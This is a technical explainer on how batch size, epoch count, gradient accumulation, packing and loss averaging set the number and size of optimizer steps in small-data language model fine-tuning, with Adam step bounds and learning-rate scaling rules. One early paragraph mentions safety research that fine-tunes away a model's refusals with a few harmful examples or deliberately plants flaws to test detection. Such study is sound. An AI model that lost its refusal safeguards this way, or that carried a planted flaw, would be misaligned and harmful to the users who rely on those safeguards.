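# Batch size, epoch count and optimizer step count in small-data fine-tuning of language models

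## How many optimizer steps does a fine-tuning run take?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a chosen dataset, after the much longer pretraining run that gave the model its general abilities. Batch size, epoch count and optimizer step count describe how a fine-tuning run uses its data. People who train models can mostly treat these numbers as engineering details when the dataset is large, but with only a hundred examples, they can determine much of what the run does. For example, training for three epochs on a hundred examples updates the model's weights 300 times with a batch size of 1, but only 3 times with a batch size of 100.

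A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs an input with a desired output, such as a question with a good answer, and training raises the probability of that output. The loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it falls as that probability rises, from about 4.6 at one in a hundred to about 0.7 at one half. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation defines the loss of a whole output as the sum of the losses of its tokens.

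The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An optimizer uses it to change the weights. In the simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, the rule is

new weights = old weights − η × g

where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the move. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, define g as an average over B examples, and B is the batch size. Each application of the rule is one optimizer step. A full pass over the training set is an epoch. Most language model fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimizer that also rescales each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, but the counting is the same.

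The number of optimizer steps is also the same for LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* guide recommends LoRA for smaller budgets because the added matrices have far fewer parameters than the model and need less memory.

Safety researchers fine-tune on little data for several reasons. They often study how easily fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, such as how few harmful examples undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, or whether a narrow set of bad examples leads to misbehaviour elsewhere. Small datasets are important to these questions because a company that sells access to fine-tuning has to worry about customers with fifty examples as well as those with fifty thousand. In other experiments, researchers deliberately give a model a flaw to test whether their methods find it. Small datasets are also more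 practical, since someone may have to write or check every example by hand, and short runs let a team repeat an experiment over many models and random seeds.

### From epochs to steps

Write N for the number of training examples, E for the number of epochs and S for the total number of optimizer steps. When B does not divide N evenly, the last batch of each epoch holds only the remainder. Training code that keeps this short batch rounds the number of batches up:

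S = E × ⌈N / B⌉

Code that discards it rounds down:

S = E × ⌊N / B⌋

With 100 examples and three epochs, the formulas give these counts:

| Batch size B | Batches in one epoch | Steps if the short batch stays | Steps if it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 full | 300 | 300 |
| 8 | 12 full, one of 4 | 39 | 36 |
| 16 | 6 full, one of 4 | 21 | 18 |
| 32 | 3 full, one of 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 64 | 1 full, one of 36 | 6 | 3 |
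| 128 | none full, one of 100 | 3 | 0 |

The phrase "three epochs on 100 examples" describes every row. Any batch size of 100 or more gives three steps, because each batch then contains the whole dataset. But if the code discards incomplete batches, a run at B = 128 takes no optimizer steps.

The last batch of an epoch counts as a full optimizer step even if it has fewer examples than the others. At B = 16, the last batch has 4 examples, so each one has a weight of one quarter in the averaged gradient, compared with one sixteenth in a full batch. The optimizer applies the scheduled learning rate in both cases. The code usually shuffles the data every epoch, which makes it random which examples land in the short batch. In a three-epoch run of 21 steps, 3 steps use these smaller batches, whose gradients are noisier.

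The remainder is negligible in pretraining. Marek and colleagues trained a small model on 600 million tokens in sequences of 512 tokens, or about 1.17 million sequences. At a batch size of 256, that takes 4,578 steps with the short final batch and 4,577 without it. The difference is negligible even in a mid-sized fine-tuning run. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026), a paper on compressing the optimizer's memory, reports 782 updates for one epoch over 50,000 examples at a batch size of 64, and the last update used the 16 examples left over. But in the 100-example run, discarding the remainder removes one of every seven steps at B = 16 and one of every two at B = 64.

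### Settings that change the count

Most people let a training library compute S from the options they set. A common choice for open models is Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose Trainer class runs the training loop. TRL, a companion library, extends that class with SFTTrainer for supervised fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation, the defaults are three epochs and eight examples per device, and TRL keeps both values. On one graphics processor (GPU), 100 examples therefore take 39 steps. Each row below changes one setting and keeps three epochs.

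| Setting | Default | Changed to | Steps (39 by default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size per device | 8 | 1 | 300 |
| Number of GPUs | depends on the machine | 8 | 6 |
| Gradient accumulation | none | 4 passes | 12 |
| Packing (TRL) | off | 5 examples to a block | 9 |
| Short last batch | kept | discarded | 36 |
| Step cap | none | 60 | 60 |

The number of GPUs is the easiest of these to overlook, because moving to another machine can change it without any edit to the script. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch, and the library combines the gradients before the optimizer updates the weights. Eight examples per device on eight GPUs make a batch of 64. When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs split a single copy. Hugging Face counts only complete copies when it computes the total batch size, so eight GPUs that hold two copies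 of a model give a batch of 16 and a run of 21 steps.

A related option, off by default, restarts training with a smaller batch each time the GPU runs out of memory, until the batch fits. With this option on, the same configuration file may produce more optimizer steps on a GPU with less memory.

#### Gradient accumulation

Accumulation separates the batch that fits in memory from the batch that the optimizer uses. The code takes a small group of examples, a mini-batch, computes its loss and its gradient, and stores the gradient without touching the weights. It does the same for the next mini-batch and adds the new gradient to the stored one. After the chosen number of passes, the optimizer makes a single update from the total and the code clears the store. In the example that Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* guide works through, four mini-batches of eight produce the same update as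 one batch of 32. The batch size that belongs in the formula for S is therefore a product:

B = examples per device × number of devices × accumulation passes

A paper that leaves out one factor of its batch size can mislead a reader who tries to repeat its runs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, lists a total batch size of 128, with one example per device and 16 accumulation passes, which implies eight devices. Someone with one GPU who copied the per-device and accumulation settings would train at a batch size of 16 and take eight times as many steps per epoch. A reader can catch the discrepancy because the paper also states the total.

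Marek and colleagues advise against gradient accumulation unless a run uses several devices with several copies of the model, because it gives up optimizer steps in exchange for a larger batch and takes memory to store the gradients. They found that small batches also train stably with suitable optimizer settings, although practitioners often accumulate because they expect large batches to be more stable. Hugging Face likewise recommends accumulation only when the larger batch does not fit in memory, because it trains no faster than a true large batch.

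Accumulation also makes the word "step" ambiguous. The guide's worked example numbers four mini-batches as steps 1 to 4, although the weights change only once. In a note on logging and saving frequency, the Trainer documentation counts each backward pass as a step, but TRL's `global_step` counter records optimizer steps. A figure of 300 steps in a paper or log could therefore mean 300 updates, or 75 updates with four backward passes each.

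#### Packing

Examples differ in length, but the rows of a batch must be equally long for a GPU to process them. The usual solution is padding, which *Packing Analysis* (2024) describes as adding filler tokens to the shorter sequences until they match the longest one in the batch, up to the model's maximum length. The loss ignores the filler tokens, and each row still holds one example.

Packing fills the unused space in each row with more examples, so N in the formula becomes the number of packed rows. TRL leaves packing off by default. When it is on, `max_length` sets the length of each row, which is 1,024 tokens by default. If a dataset has 100 examples of 200 tokens each, five fit in a row and the dataset shrinks to 20 rows. A batch size of 8 then gives three steps per epoch instead of 13. The configured batch size is still 8, but a full batch now contains 40 examples.

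At the scale of commercial models, a batch can contain far more examples than rows. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes a first stage of fine-tuning with a batch size of 64 and rows of 256,000 tokens, then a second with a batch size of 32 and rows of 512,000 tokens. The nominal batch size halved, but a batch could still hold about 16 million tokens. Comparing a packed run with an unpacked one requires the average number of examples per row.

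#### The short last batch

Hugging Face keeps an incomplete last batch by default. When training uses several devices, the library also repeats examples from the start of the dataset by default until every device has an equal share, so a few examples appear twice in an epoch.

Accumulation makes the remainder harder to predict, because the option to keep or discard the last batch applies to mini-batches and doesn't control what happens when they run out partway through an accumulation cycle. An undated post on the company's forum, *Trainer seems to drop last incomplete batch even if Dataloader is set*, describes a run with 60 examples, two GPUs, two examples per device and eight accumulation passes, which make a batch size of 32. With the last batch kept, the writer expected two steps per epoch but found only one in the log.

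The code change *fix ZeroDivisionError and epoch counting* (Yih-Dar, 2020) probably explains the log. The Trainer then divided the number of mini-batches by the number of accumulation passes and rounded down, with a minimum of one step per epoch. Sixty examples at four per pass make 15 complete mini-batches, so the option had nothing to discard. With 8 accumulation passes, 15 divided by 8 rounds down to one step per epoch. Under the same rule, the accumulation run in the table above would take 9 steps rather than 12.

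Later versions did take a step on the incomplete cycle, but for a time the gradient for that step was too small. hutaiHang (2025), a contributor to Transformers, pointed out that the code always divided each mini-batch's loss by the configured number of passes, even when the final cycle of an epoch had fewer. With four configured passes and one mini-batch left over, the last gradient is a quarter of its proper size. The proposed fix divides by the actual number of mini-batches in the cycle.

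These details hardly matter for a dataset of 50,000 examples, but with 60 examples over three epochs, the run may take three steps or six, depending on the library version. The "Total optimization steps" line that the Trainer prints when a run begins is a better guide than the formula.

#### A cap on the number of steps

The last setting in the table, `max_steps`, is off by default. When set to a positive number, it overrides the epoch count, and the Trainer repeats the dataset as needed to reach that many steps. With 100 examples and a batch size of 8, a `max_steps` of 60 gives about 4.6 epochs.

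One user misread this setting in the forum thread *Explicitly set number of training steps using Trainer*, asking whether a cap of a million steps at a batch size of 32 equals 31,250 epochs. The reply was that the cap counts weight updates, so the number of epochs is the cap divided by the number of batches in the dataset. With gradient accumulation, each update uses several batches, so the cap must be divided by the number of updates per epoch instead.

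A cap also means that adding GPUs changes the number of epochs rather than the number of steps. Without a cap, moving the 100-example run from one GPU to eight keeps the epochs at three and cuts the steps from 39 to 6. With a cap of 60 steps, the same move keeps the steps at 60 and raises the epochs from 4.6 to 30, because each epoch takes only two steps on eight GPUs.

### How loss averaging weights the examples

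Two runs with the same S can still differ in how much each example contributes to a step, depending on how the code averages token losses across examples of different lengths. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch gives an example with n tokens a weight of n divided by the total number of tokens in the batch. Averaging within each example first, and then across examples, gives every example a weight of 1/B.

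*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, illustrates the difference between averaging loss by example and by token with two sequences. One has five tokens, four with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 10, for an average of 2.8. The other has ten tokens, nine with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 10, for an average of 1.9. Averaging by example gives (2.8 + 1.9) / 2 = 2.35, while averaging by token gives 33 / 15 = 2.2. The results differ because averaging by example gives each token in the short sequence twice the weight of each token in the long one.

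The choice between averaging the loss by token and by example could matter a good deal in safety work, where datasets may mix curt refusals with long answers. In a batch of seven 20-token refusals and one 500-token answer, averaging by token gives the answer 78% of the weight, while averaging by example gives it 12.5%. A researcher who thinks of this dataset as seven-eighths refusals would be training mostly on the long answer if the loss were averaged by token.

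Another setting controls which tokens count toward the loss. TRL counts only the output tokens when the dataset stores inputs and outputs in separate prompt and completion fields. When the dataset stores whole conversations, TRL counts every token by default, including the user's messages, so a long question adds to its example's weight. The researcher can choose to count only the assistant's messages instead.

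At a batch size of B = 1, token averaging and per-example averaging give the same loss, because each step uses one example and the code divides that example's loss by its length. As B grows, token averaging shifts weight towards long examples. Raising the batch size from 1 to 100 under token averaging therefore changes the relative weight of the examples as well as the number of steps.

Neither average is correct in general. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a first stage that averages over all output tokens and a second that averages within each conversation so that long outputs dominate less. The problem in 2024 was that widely used software switched between the two averages with no notice to users.

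#### The accumulation bug of 2024

Daniel and Michael (2024) reported in *Bugs in LLM Training*, an October 2024 post on the site of their fine-tuning library Unsloth, that gradient accumulation did not reproduce the large batch it was supposed to imitate. They credited a 2021 discovery of the problem and a rediscovery the week before their post. They held the total batch size at 16 and split it in different ways, from one mini-batch of 16 to sixteen mini-batches of 1. The loss curves should all have matched, but runs with more mini-batches had higher reported loss.

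The curves differed because the code divided each mini-batch's loss by the number of tokens in that mini-batch, then averaged the results over the passes. This gave each mini-batch equal weight however many tokens it held. With one example per pass, an average over tokens becomes an average over examples. The textbook's two sequences have a loss of 2.2 when processed together in one mini-batch, but 2.35 when accumulated over two passes. When Daniel and Michael removed the division, the curves lined up, which ruled out rounding error as the main explanation.

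They also argued that faulty accumulation always gives a higher loss than the full batch. Their proof assumes that every example has the same total loss regardless of length, so shorter examples have a higher loss per token. Without that assumption, the error can raise or lower the loss, depending on whether the mini-batches with fewer tokens have a higher or lower loss per token. Faulty accumulation also affected the trained weights. In a LoRA run, the distance between the accumulated and full-batch weights grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of passes rose, compared with 0.0068 that they attributed to floating-point rounding. Whether these distances are large is hard to judge without knowing the overall size of the LoRA weights.

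The team behind an openly documented family of models had run into the same problem from another direction. *Tulu 3* (2024) recounts a gap in performance between models trained in the team's own framework, Open-Instruct, and models trained elsewhere, and traces most of it to this averaging. For two examples with total losses l₁ and l₂ and token counts n₁ and n₂, a single mini-batch gives

L = (l₁ + l₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

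while two accumulated passes give

L = (l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂) / 2

Averaging across GPUs causes the same distortion, so the weight of an example could depend on how many devices a team happened to use.

There are two ways to weight all tokens equally however the code splits the batch. The Tulu team summed the token losses instead of averaging them. The summed loss grows with the number of tokens in the batch, so the team had to adjust its learning rate. *When Data is the Algorithm* notes that summing remains the default in Open-Instruct. Hugging Face, working with the Unsloth developers, kept the average and corrected the denominator. Its Trainer now divides by the number of prediction targets in all the mini-batches of a step, and by default it combines that count across devices. Researchers who write their own loss function have to use the count themselves; otherwise the Trainer divides by the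 number of passes.

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found the bug still present in two other popular training frameworks, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, in April 2026. To measure its effect, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 46,000 worked solutions, with three random seeds for each version of the code. Correcting the average alone raised the mean benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, a difference about as large as the spread between seeds. This is reassuring for large datasets, but the bug might matter more in a run of ten steps on examples of very uneven length, where there are fewer batches over which the errors could even out.

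A separate fault lowered scores far more in the same experiments. DeepSpeed, a library that many frameworks use to save memory, can move the optimizer's work from the GPU to the computer's main processor. From September 2024, its code for doing this silently dropped every gradient after the first mini-batch's in each accumulation cycle. Fixing this alone raised the mean score from 48.3 to 53.4. Limozin and colleagues list TRL among the affected frameworks, and DeepSpeed has since adopted their correction. A run with this fault still takes the number of steps given by the formula, but with eight accumulation passes and a stated batch size of 64, only 8 examples contribute to each step.

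## How far does a run with Adam move the weights?

In stochastic gradient descent, the length of a step is the learning rate times the gradient, so the step count alone is a poor guide to how far the weights move. Adam removes most of the dependence on the gradient's size, so its learning rate sets the length of a typical step. The learning rate times the number of steps is then a rough upper limit on how far each weight can move. The actual distance also depends on how consistent the gradients are from step to step, which depends partly on batch size.

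### One Adam step

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define them at step t as

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

where gₜ is the weight's gradient at that step. The first is an average of recent gradients and the second an average of their squares. With the default values, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and v the last thousand. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early on, so Adam corrects them:

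m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)  and  v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

It then changes the weight:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero.

At the first step, m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its absolute value, so their ratio is either 1 or −1. A weight with a gradient of 0.02 and one with a gradient of 0.00002 therefore both move by about η. Larger gradients still make the loss fall faster, because moving every weight by η against its gradient lowers the loss by roughly η times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), a study of how quickly language models take in changed facts, uses this sum to measure the initial speed of learning.

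Later steps are also insensitive to the scale of the gradients. If every gradient were 100 times larger, m̂ and √v̂ would both grow by a factor of 100 and the step would stay the same. The length of a step depends instead on how consistent successive gradients are. Gradients of opposite sign cancel in m̂ but not in v̂, because squares are always positive. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) works through both extremes and shows that a constant gradient gives steps of exactly η, while one that keeps alternating between +g and −g gives steps close to zero.

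This assumes that ε is negligible, which may not hold for very small gradients. NVIDIA's *Epsilon ε in Adam optimizer* warns that an ε of 10⁻⁸ is not small next to √v̂ in modern language models and strongly affects updates early in training. Miahi and Belilovsky consider such gradients rare in the reinforcement learning runs they studied. ε can only shorten a step, so any upper bound on movement still holds.

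### How long can a step be?

Kingma and Ba give two bounds on the length of a step, ignoring ε. If 1 − β₁ is greater than √(1 − β₂), the step is at most η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂). Otherwise it is at most η. With the default β₁ and β₂, the first bound applies and equals about 3.16η. Kingma and Ba say steps can get that large only in the extreme case of a weight whose gradient has been zero at every step except the current one. In more common conditions, they treat η as an approximate limit.

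A step can exceed the first bound, however. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that it can approach 7.27η at the default settings, or 1.16η with β₂ = 0.95, a common choice in language model training. Getting near 7.27η takes a contrived gradient history. When they fed Adam 100,000 gradients close to zero followed by a series of large ones, the step peaked at 6.57η after twelve of the large gradients. They expect steps to stay near η in practice, though they had not measured this directly during training.

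A short run has too few past gradients for Adam to take steps much larger than the learning rate η. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes a personalization method that fits eight numbers per user in ten Adam steps, and proves a bound on step size for runs of any length. At the default settings, none of the first ten steps can exceed 1.044η, but by step 50 the limit rises to 1.61η. The step size depends on the ratio m̂/√v̂, where m̂ is a weighted average of the gradients and v̂ is a weighted average of their squares. If both used the same weights, the ratio could never exceed 1, because the average of a set of numbers is never larger than the square root of their average square. It can exceed 1 only because m̂ gives more weight to recent gradients than v̂ does, and this makes little difference in the first few steps, when all the gradients are recent.

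### The summed learning rate

A weight cannot end up further from its starting point than the total length of its steps. If each step is at most about η, then

|w_S − w₀| ≲ η₁ + η₂ + … + η_S

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t. The right-hand side is the summed learning rate. With a constant learning rate it is simply S × η.

At a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, summing the learning rate over the steps gives an approximate ceiling on each weight's movement of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ after five steps and 2.5 × 10⁻³ after fifty. Adding up the strict bounds from *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* gives almost the same figure for five steps and about 3.1 × 10⁻³ for fifty. The simple sum is therefore about a fifth too low at fifty steps, which is still accurate enough for comparing runs.

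Miahi and Belilovsky measured the weights of five open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found median absolute values between 0.010 and 0.018. Five steps can move a weight of that size by 1% to 3%, and fifty steps by 14% to 26%.

Even if the weights move by no more than 2%, a layer's output can change by much more, because each output is a weighted sum of many inputs and small changes can add up. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, recount an argument that the contributions of random initial weights partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the sum of an update's contributions grows in proportion to that number. With 4,096 inputs, the first sum grows by a factor of 64 and the second by a factor of 4,096. If all of an update's contributions had the same sign, an update one sixty-fourth the size of the weights,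 or 1.6%, could therefore change the output by as much as the weights themselves contribute. This is an extreme case, because pretrained weights are not random and the contributions of real updates partly cancel too. Still, the summed learning rate limits how far the weights move without putting a comparable limit on how much the model's behaviour changes.

The ceiling also applies to LoRA's adapter matrices. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) estimates that one AdamW step changes the entries of an adapter matrix by roughly the learning rate, so the summed learning rate limits how far those entries can move. LoRA changes the original layer by the product of two such matrices, so the same summed learning rate can correspond to a different change in the layer than it would in full fine-tuning.

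Most runs stay well below the ceiling. *AdaMuon* (2025), a paper on a competing optimizer, takes 0.2 as the typical size of Adam's update before multiplication by the learning rate, based on earlier measurements in large-scale training. The blog post *Why is Adam's Update RMS 0.2?* attributes this figure to noise, arguing that a single batch gradient contains so little signal that it can be modeled as random numbers. If successive gradients are independent noise, averaging them with β₁ = 0.9 multiplies their typical size by √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23, which is close to the reported 0.2.

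### Expected movement when the gradient stays constant

A ceiling cannot show how batch size affects the distance actually covered. For that, it helps to have a model simple enough to solve. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, start from one in which the loss is linear in the weights, so the true gradient ḡ is the same everywhere. Each batch gradient equals ḡ plus independent random noise with standard deviation σ. They use RMSprop, which is essentially Adam without the averaging of gradients in m, and assume that v has settled at its expected value, ḡ² + σ². Each step is then

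change in w ≈ −η gₜ / √(ḡ² + σ²)

What happens next depends on which of ḡ and σ is larger.

In the noise-dominated case, σ is much larger than ḡ and the denominator is close to σ. A step has an average of ηḡ/σ, directed against the gradient, and a random part with standard deviation η. Over k steps the averages add up directly. The random parts partly cancel, and their combined standard deviation grows only with the square root of k:

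shared drift = (kη/σ) × ḡ

random spread = η√k

Batch size enters through σ. If s is the standard deviation of the gradient across single examples, averaging over B independently drawn examples reduces it to σ = s/√B. The number of steps is k = EN/B, ignoring remainders. Substituting both gives

shared drift = ηEN ḡ / (s√B)

random spread = η√(EN/B)

At a fixed learning rate and number of epochs, the drift and the spread are both inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Raising B from 1 to 16 cuts the number of steps sixteenfold, but each step moves four times as far along the shared direction, so the drift falls fourfold. The spread also falls fourfold. Multiplying the learning rate by four would restore both, which is the idea behind the square-root rule. The ratio of drift to spread is √(EN) × ḡ/s, which doesn't depend on B, so in this model a larger batch moves the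 weights less but leaves the movement just as random relative to its size.

In the signal-dominated case, ḡ is much larger than σ and the denominator is close to the absolute value of ḡ. Every step has a length of about η and points the same way, so the total movement is

kη = ηEN/B

In this case, a single example already gives the right direction, so a larger batch does not make up for the lost steps. Raising B from 1 to 16 cuts both the number of steps and the distance the weights move by a factor of 16.

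The table shows both cases for one epoch on 1,000 examples with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The mean gradient is 0.01 times the standard deviation across examples in the noise-dominated rows and 10 times in the signal-dominated rows.

| Case | B | Steps (N/B) | Shared drift | Random spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-dominated | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Noise-dominated | 16 | 62.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
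| Signal-dominated | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Signal-dominated | 16 | 62.5 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

A real run at B = 16 would take 63 steps if it kept the short last batch, which barely changes the figures. For both weights, the summed learning rate is 0.01 at B = 1 and 0.000625 at B = 16. The signal-dominated weight moves nearly this maximum distance, while the drift of the noise-dominated weight is only 1% of it at B = 1 and 4% at B = 16. So two runs with equal summed learning rates can move the weights very different distances if one dataset is much more uniform than the other.

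Many weights will fall between the two cases. A weight crosses from noise-dominated to signal-dominated when σ equals ḡ, which happens at a batch size of (s/ḡ)². If a weight's mean gradient is 0.3 times the standard deviation across examples, that batch size is about 11. Such a weight is noise-dominated at B = 1 and slightly signal-dominated at B = 16, and its drift falls about sixfold from the first to the second. Because the ratio of signal to noise differs from weight to weight, raising the batch size from 1 to 16 should reduce movement across the model by a factor of between 4 and 16.

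The explanation for the 0.2 figure suggests that noise usually dominates in large-scale training. It might not dominate when fine-tuning on a few hundred near-identical examples, especially in the first steps, when every example may push the model towards the same new format or tone.

The model that gives a spread of η√k leaves out Adam's averaging of gradients, which reduces the typical update to 0.2η. Averaging also spreads the effect of one gradient over the following ten or so steps, so consecutive steps point in similar directions and cancel less. Over a run much longer than ten steps, the smaller steps and reduced cancellation roughly balance, and the spread is still close to η√k. In very short runs, Adam's averages behave differently.

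### Where the model departs from real training

A linear loss has no minimum, so the model's weights keep moving at the same speed. In real training, the gradient changes direction as the weights move, and it shrinks as the model learns to produce the desired outputs. Kingma and Ba point out that the ratio of m̂ to √v̂ usually falls near an optimum, where noise outweighs the remaining signal, which shortens Adam's steps.

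Steps also shorten when a noiseless gradient shrinks quickly, because large early gradients stay in v longer than in m. Suppose a weight's gradient is constant for 50 steps and then drops to a tenth of its size for 50 more. At step 100, m̂ has almost fully adjusted, but v̂ is still about half its original value, so the step is only about 0.15η. Assuming a constant drift would considerably overestimate the weight's movement in the second half of this run. *Specialists Learn Faster* addresses a related problem when it predicts how many steps a model needs to learn a changed fact. It multiplies the speed of the first step by a fitted factor to approximate the average speed over the run.

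#### Learning-rate schedules

The calculations so far use a constant learning rate, but many runs vary it. *Straight to Zero* (2025) argues for lowering it linearly to zero in language model training. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) raise it over the first 10% of steps and then lower it linearly to zero. With either schedule, the learning rates sum to about half the peak rate times the number of steps. The ceiling for fifty steps with a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is then 1.25 × 10⁻³ instead of 2.5 × 10⁻³.

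In the noise-dominated model, the drift is proportional to the sum of the learning rates, and the spread is proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares. Compared with a constant rate, linear decay to zero therefore halves the drift but reduces the spread only to 58%. With only a few steps, it is safer to add up the actual rates. For example, five steps at 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the peak rate sum to 3 times the peak, while the halving rule would give 2.5 times.

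#### Shuffled data

Malladi and colleagues' noise formula assumes that each batch is drawn at random with replacement. Fine-tuning code usually shuffles the dataset and uses every example once per epoch. If the gradients and Adam's denominator stayed constant, the batches in a complete epoch would average to exactly the gradient of the whole dataset, whatever their order. The random spread would then come only from which 1,000 examples were sampled for the dataset. The fourfold reduction still holds after this correction, because total movement in the noise-dominated case is still proportional to 1/√B.

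#### Rounding

The number format can also prevent a weight from moving. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language model training, stores so few digits that it rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ for a weight of 0.01. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models with reinforcement learning at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and found that a step left the BF16 values of about 99% of weights unchanged.

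How much this matters depends on how the software stores the weights. Mixed-precision training keeps a more exact 32-bit copy, where small changes accumulate until they are large enough to alter the rounded value. At that learning rate, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction to move from the middle of one rounding interval into the next. If the software stores the weights only in BF16, rounding discards these small changes at each step, so they never accumulate. A thousand steps of 10⁻⁵ could then leave a weight of 0.01 unchanged, even though the learning rate summed over those steps is also 0.01.

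### Why weight decay does little in a short run

AdamW, the version of Adam that most language model training uses, also pulls every weight towards zero. Its update is

wₜ = (1 − ηλ) wₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

where λ is the weight decay, which *Straight to Zero* gives as typically 0.1 in language model training. Each step removes a fraction ηλ of the weight. Wang and Aitchison show that the inverse, 1/(ηλ), is roughly the number of recent steps whose updates still count in the current weights. With η = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, this is 200,000 steps.

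A run of 300 steps covers only a tiny part of that timescale. Decay shrinks a weight by 0.15% over the run, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a weight of 0.01. The ceiling set by the summed learning rate is 0.015, a thousand times larger. Even if the gradients were pure noise, the random spread would be about 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, nearly sixty times the effect of decay. The ratio of decay to the ceiling is λ|w|, or 0.001 for this weight, regardless of the learning rate or the number of steps.

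In LoRA, weight decay acts only on the added matrices, so it pulls the model back towards its original, frozen weights. At these settings, it shrinks the added matrices by the same 0.15% over 300 steps, so the effect is just as weak.

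## How should the learning rate change when the batch size changes?

At a fixed learning rate and number of epochs, a larger batch means fewer optimizer steps, so the weights move less. Raising the learning rate can make up for this, but the right increase depends on the optimizer and the goal. The goal may be to reproduce a run at a new batch size, so that the model changes in the same way and by the same amount, or to get the lowest possible loss at that batch size. The best-known rule for Adam comes from a theory about reproducing runs, but most experiments that test it measure which learning rate gives the lowest loss.

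### The linear rule for stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate times the gradient. In the linear-loss model from the previous section, where the average gradient ḡ and the noise σ stay constant, k steps give

shared drift = kη × ḡ

random spread = ησ√k

Substituting σ = s/√B and k = EN/B, as before, gives

shared drift = ηEN ḡ / B

random spread = ηs√(EN) / B

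The linear rule multiplies the learning rate η by the same factor as the batch size B, which keeps the ratio η/B constant. For example, one step on 32 examples at a learning rate of 4η has about the same effect as four steps on 8 examples at η, provided that the gradient hardly changes over those four steps.

Researchers disagreed for several years about how to scale the learning rate with batch size. The Princeton blog post *How to Scale Hyperparameters as Batch Size Increases*, from Malladi's group, recounts that Krizhevsky derived a square-root rule for stochastic gradient descent in 2014 but noted that linear scaling worked better in practice. In 2017, Hoffer and colleagues also arrived at the square-root rule, while Goyal and colleagues derived the linear rule while training an image classifier in one hour. Keeping the random part of a single step, ηs/√B, constant gives the square-root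 rule. But a run with larger batches takes fewer steps, and keeping the random part constant over the whole run gives the linear rule.

### The square-root rule for Adam

When noise dominates, the same model gives a drift of kηḡ/σ and a spread of η√k for Adam. A batch κ times larger divides k by κ and σ by √κ, so the drift and the spread both fall by a factor of √κ. Multiplying the learning rate by √κ restores them.

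The learning rate is only part of the rule that Malladi and colleagues derive. For a batch κ times larger and the same number of epochs, they set

η′ = η√κ

β₁′ = 1 − κ(1 − β₁)

β₂′ = 1 − κ(1 − β₂)

ε′ = ε/√κ

The changes to β₁ and β₂ keep Adam's moving averages covering the same number of examples. With β₁ = 0.9, the average of gradients covers about 1/(1 − β₁) = 10 steps, or 80 examples at a batch size of 8. At a batch size of 32, the rule gives β₁ = 0.6, which covers about 2.5 steps, also 80 examples. The constant ε shrinks because the gradient size it is added to in the denominator shrinks by the same factor.

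The table applies the rule to three epochs on 1,000 examples, starting from a batch size of 8.

| B | κ | Steps | η | β₁ | β₂ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 375 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 32 | 4 | 96 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 | 0.996 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 64 | 8 | 48 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 | 0.992 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 128 | 16 | 24 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | −0.6 | 0.984 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The last row is unusable because β₁ cannot be negative. If β₁ starts at 0.9, the full rule works only up to a tenfold increase in batch size. The Princeton post advises starting from a run with a larger batch if the rule gives extreme settings. Scaling the batch size down always gives valid values. For example, reducing it from 128 to 8 changes β₁ from 0.9 to 0.994.

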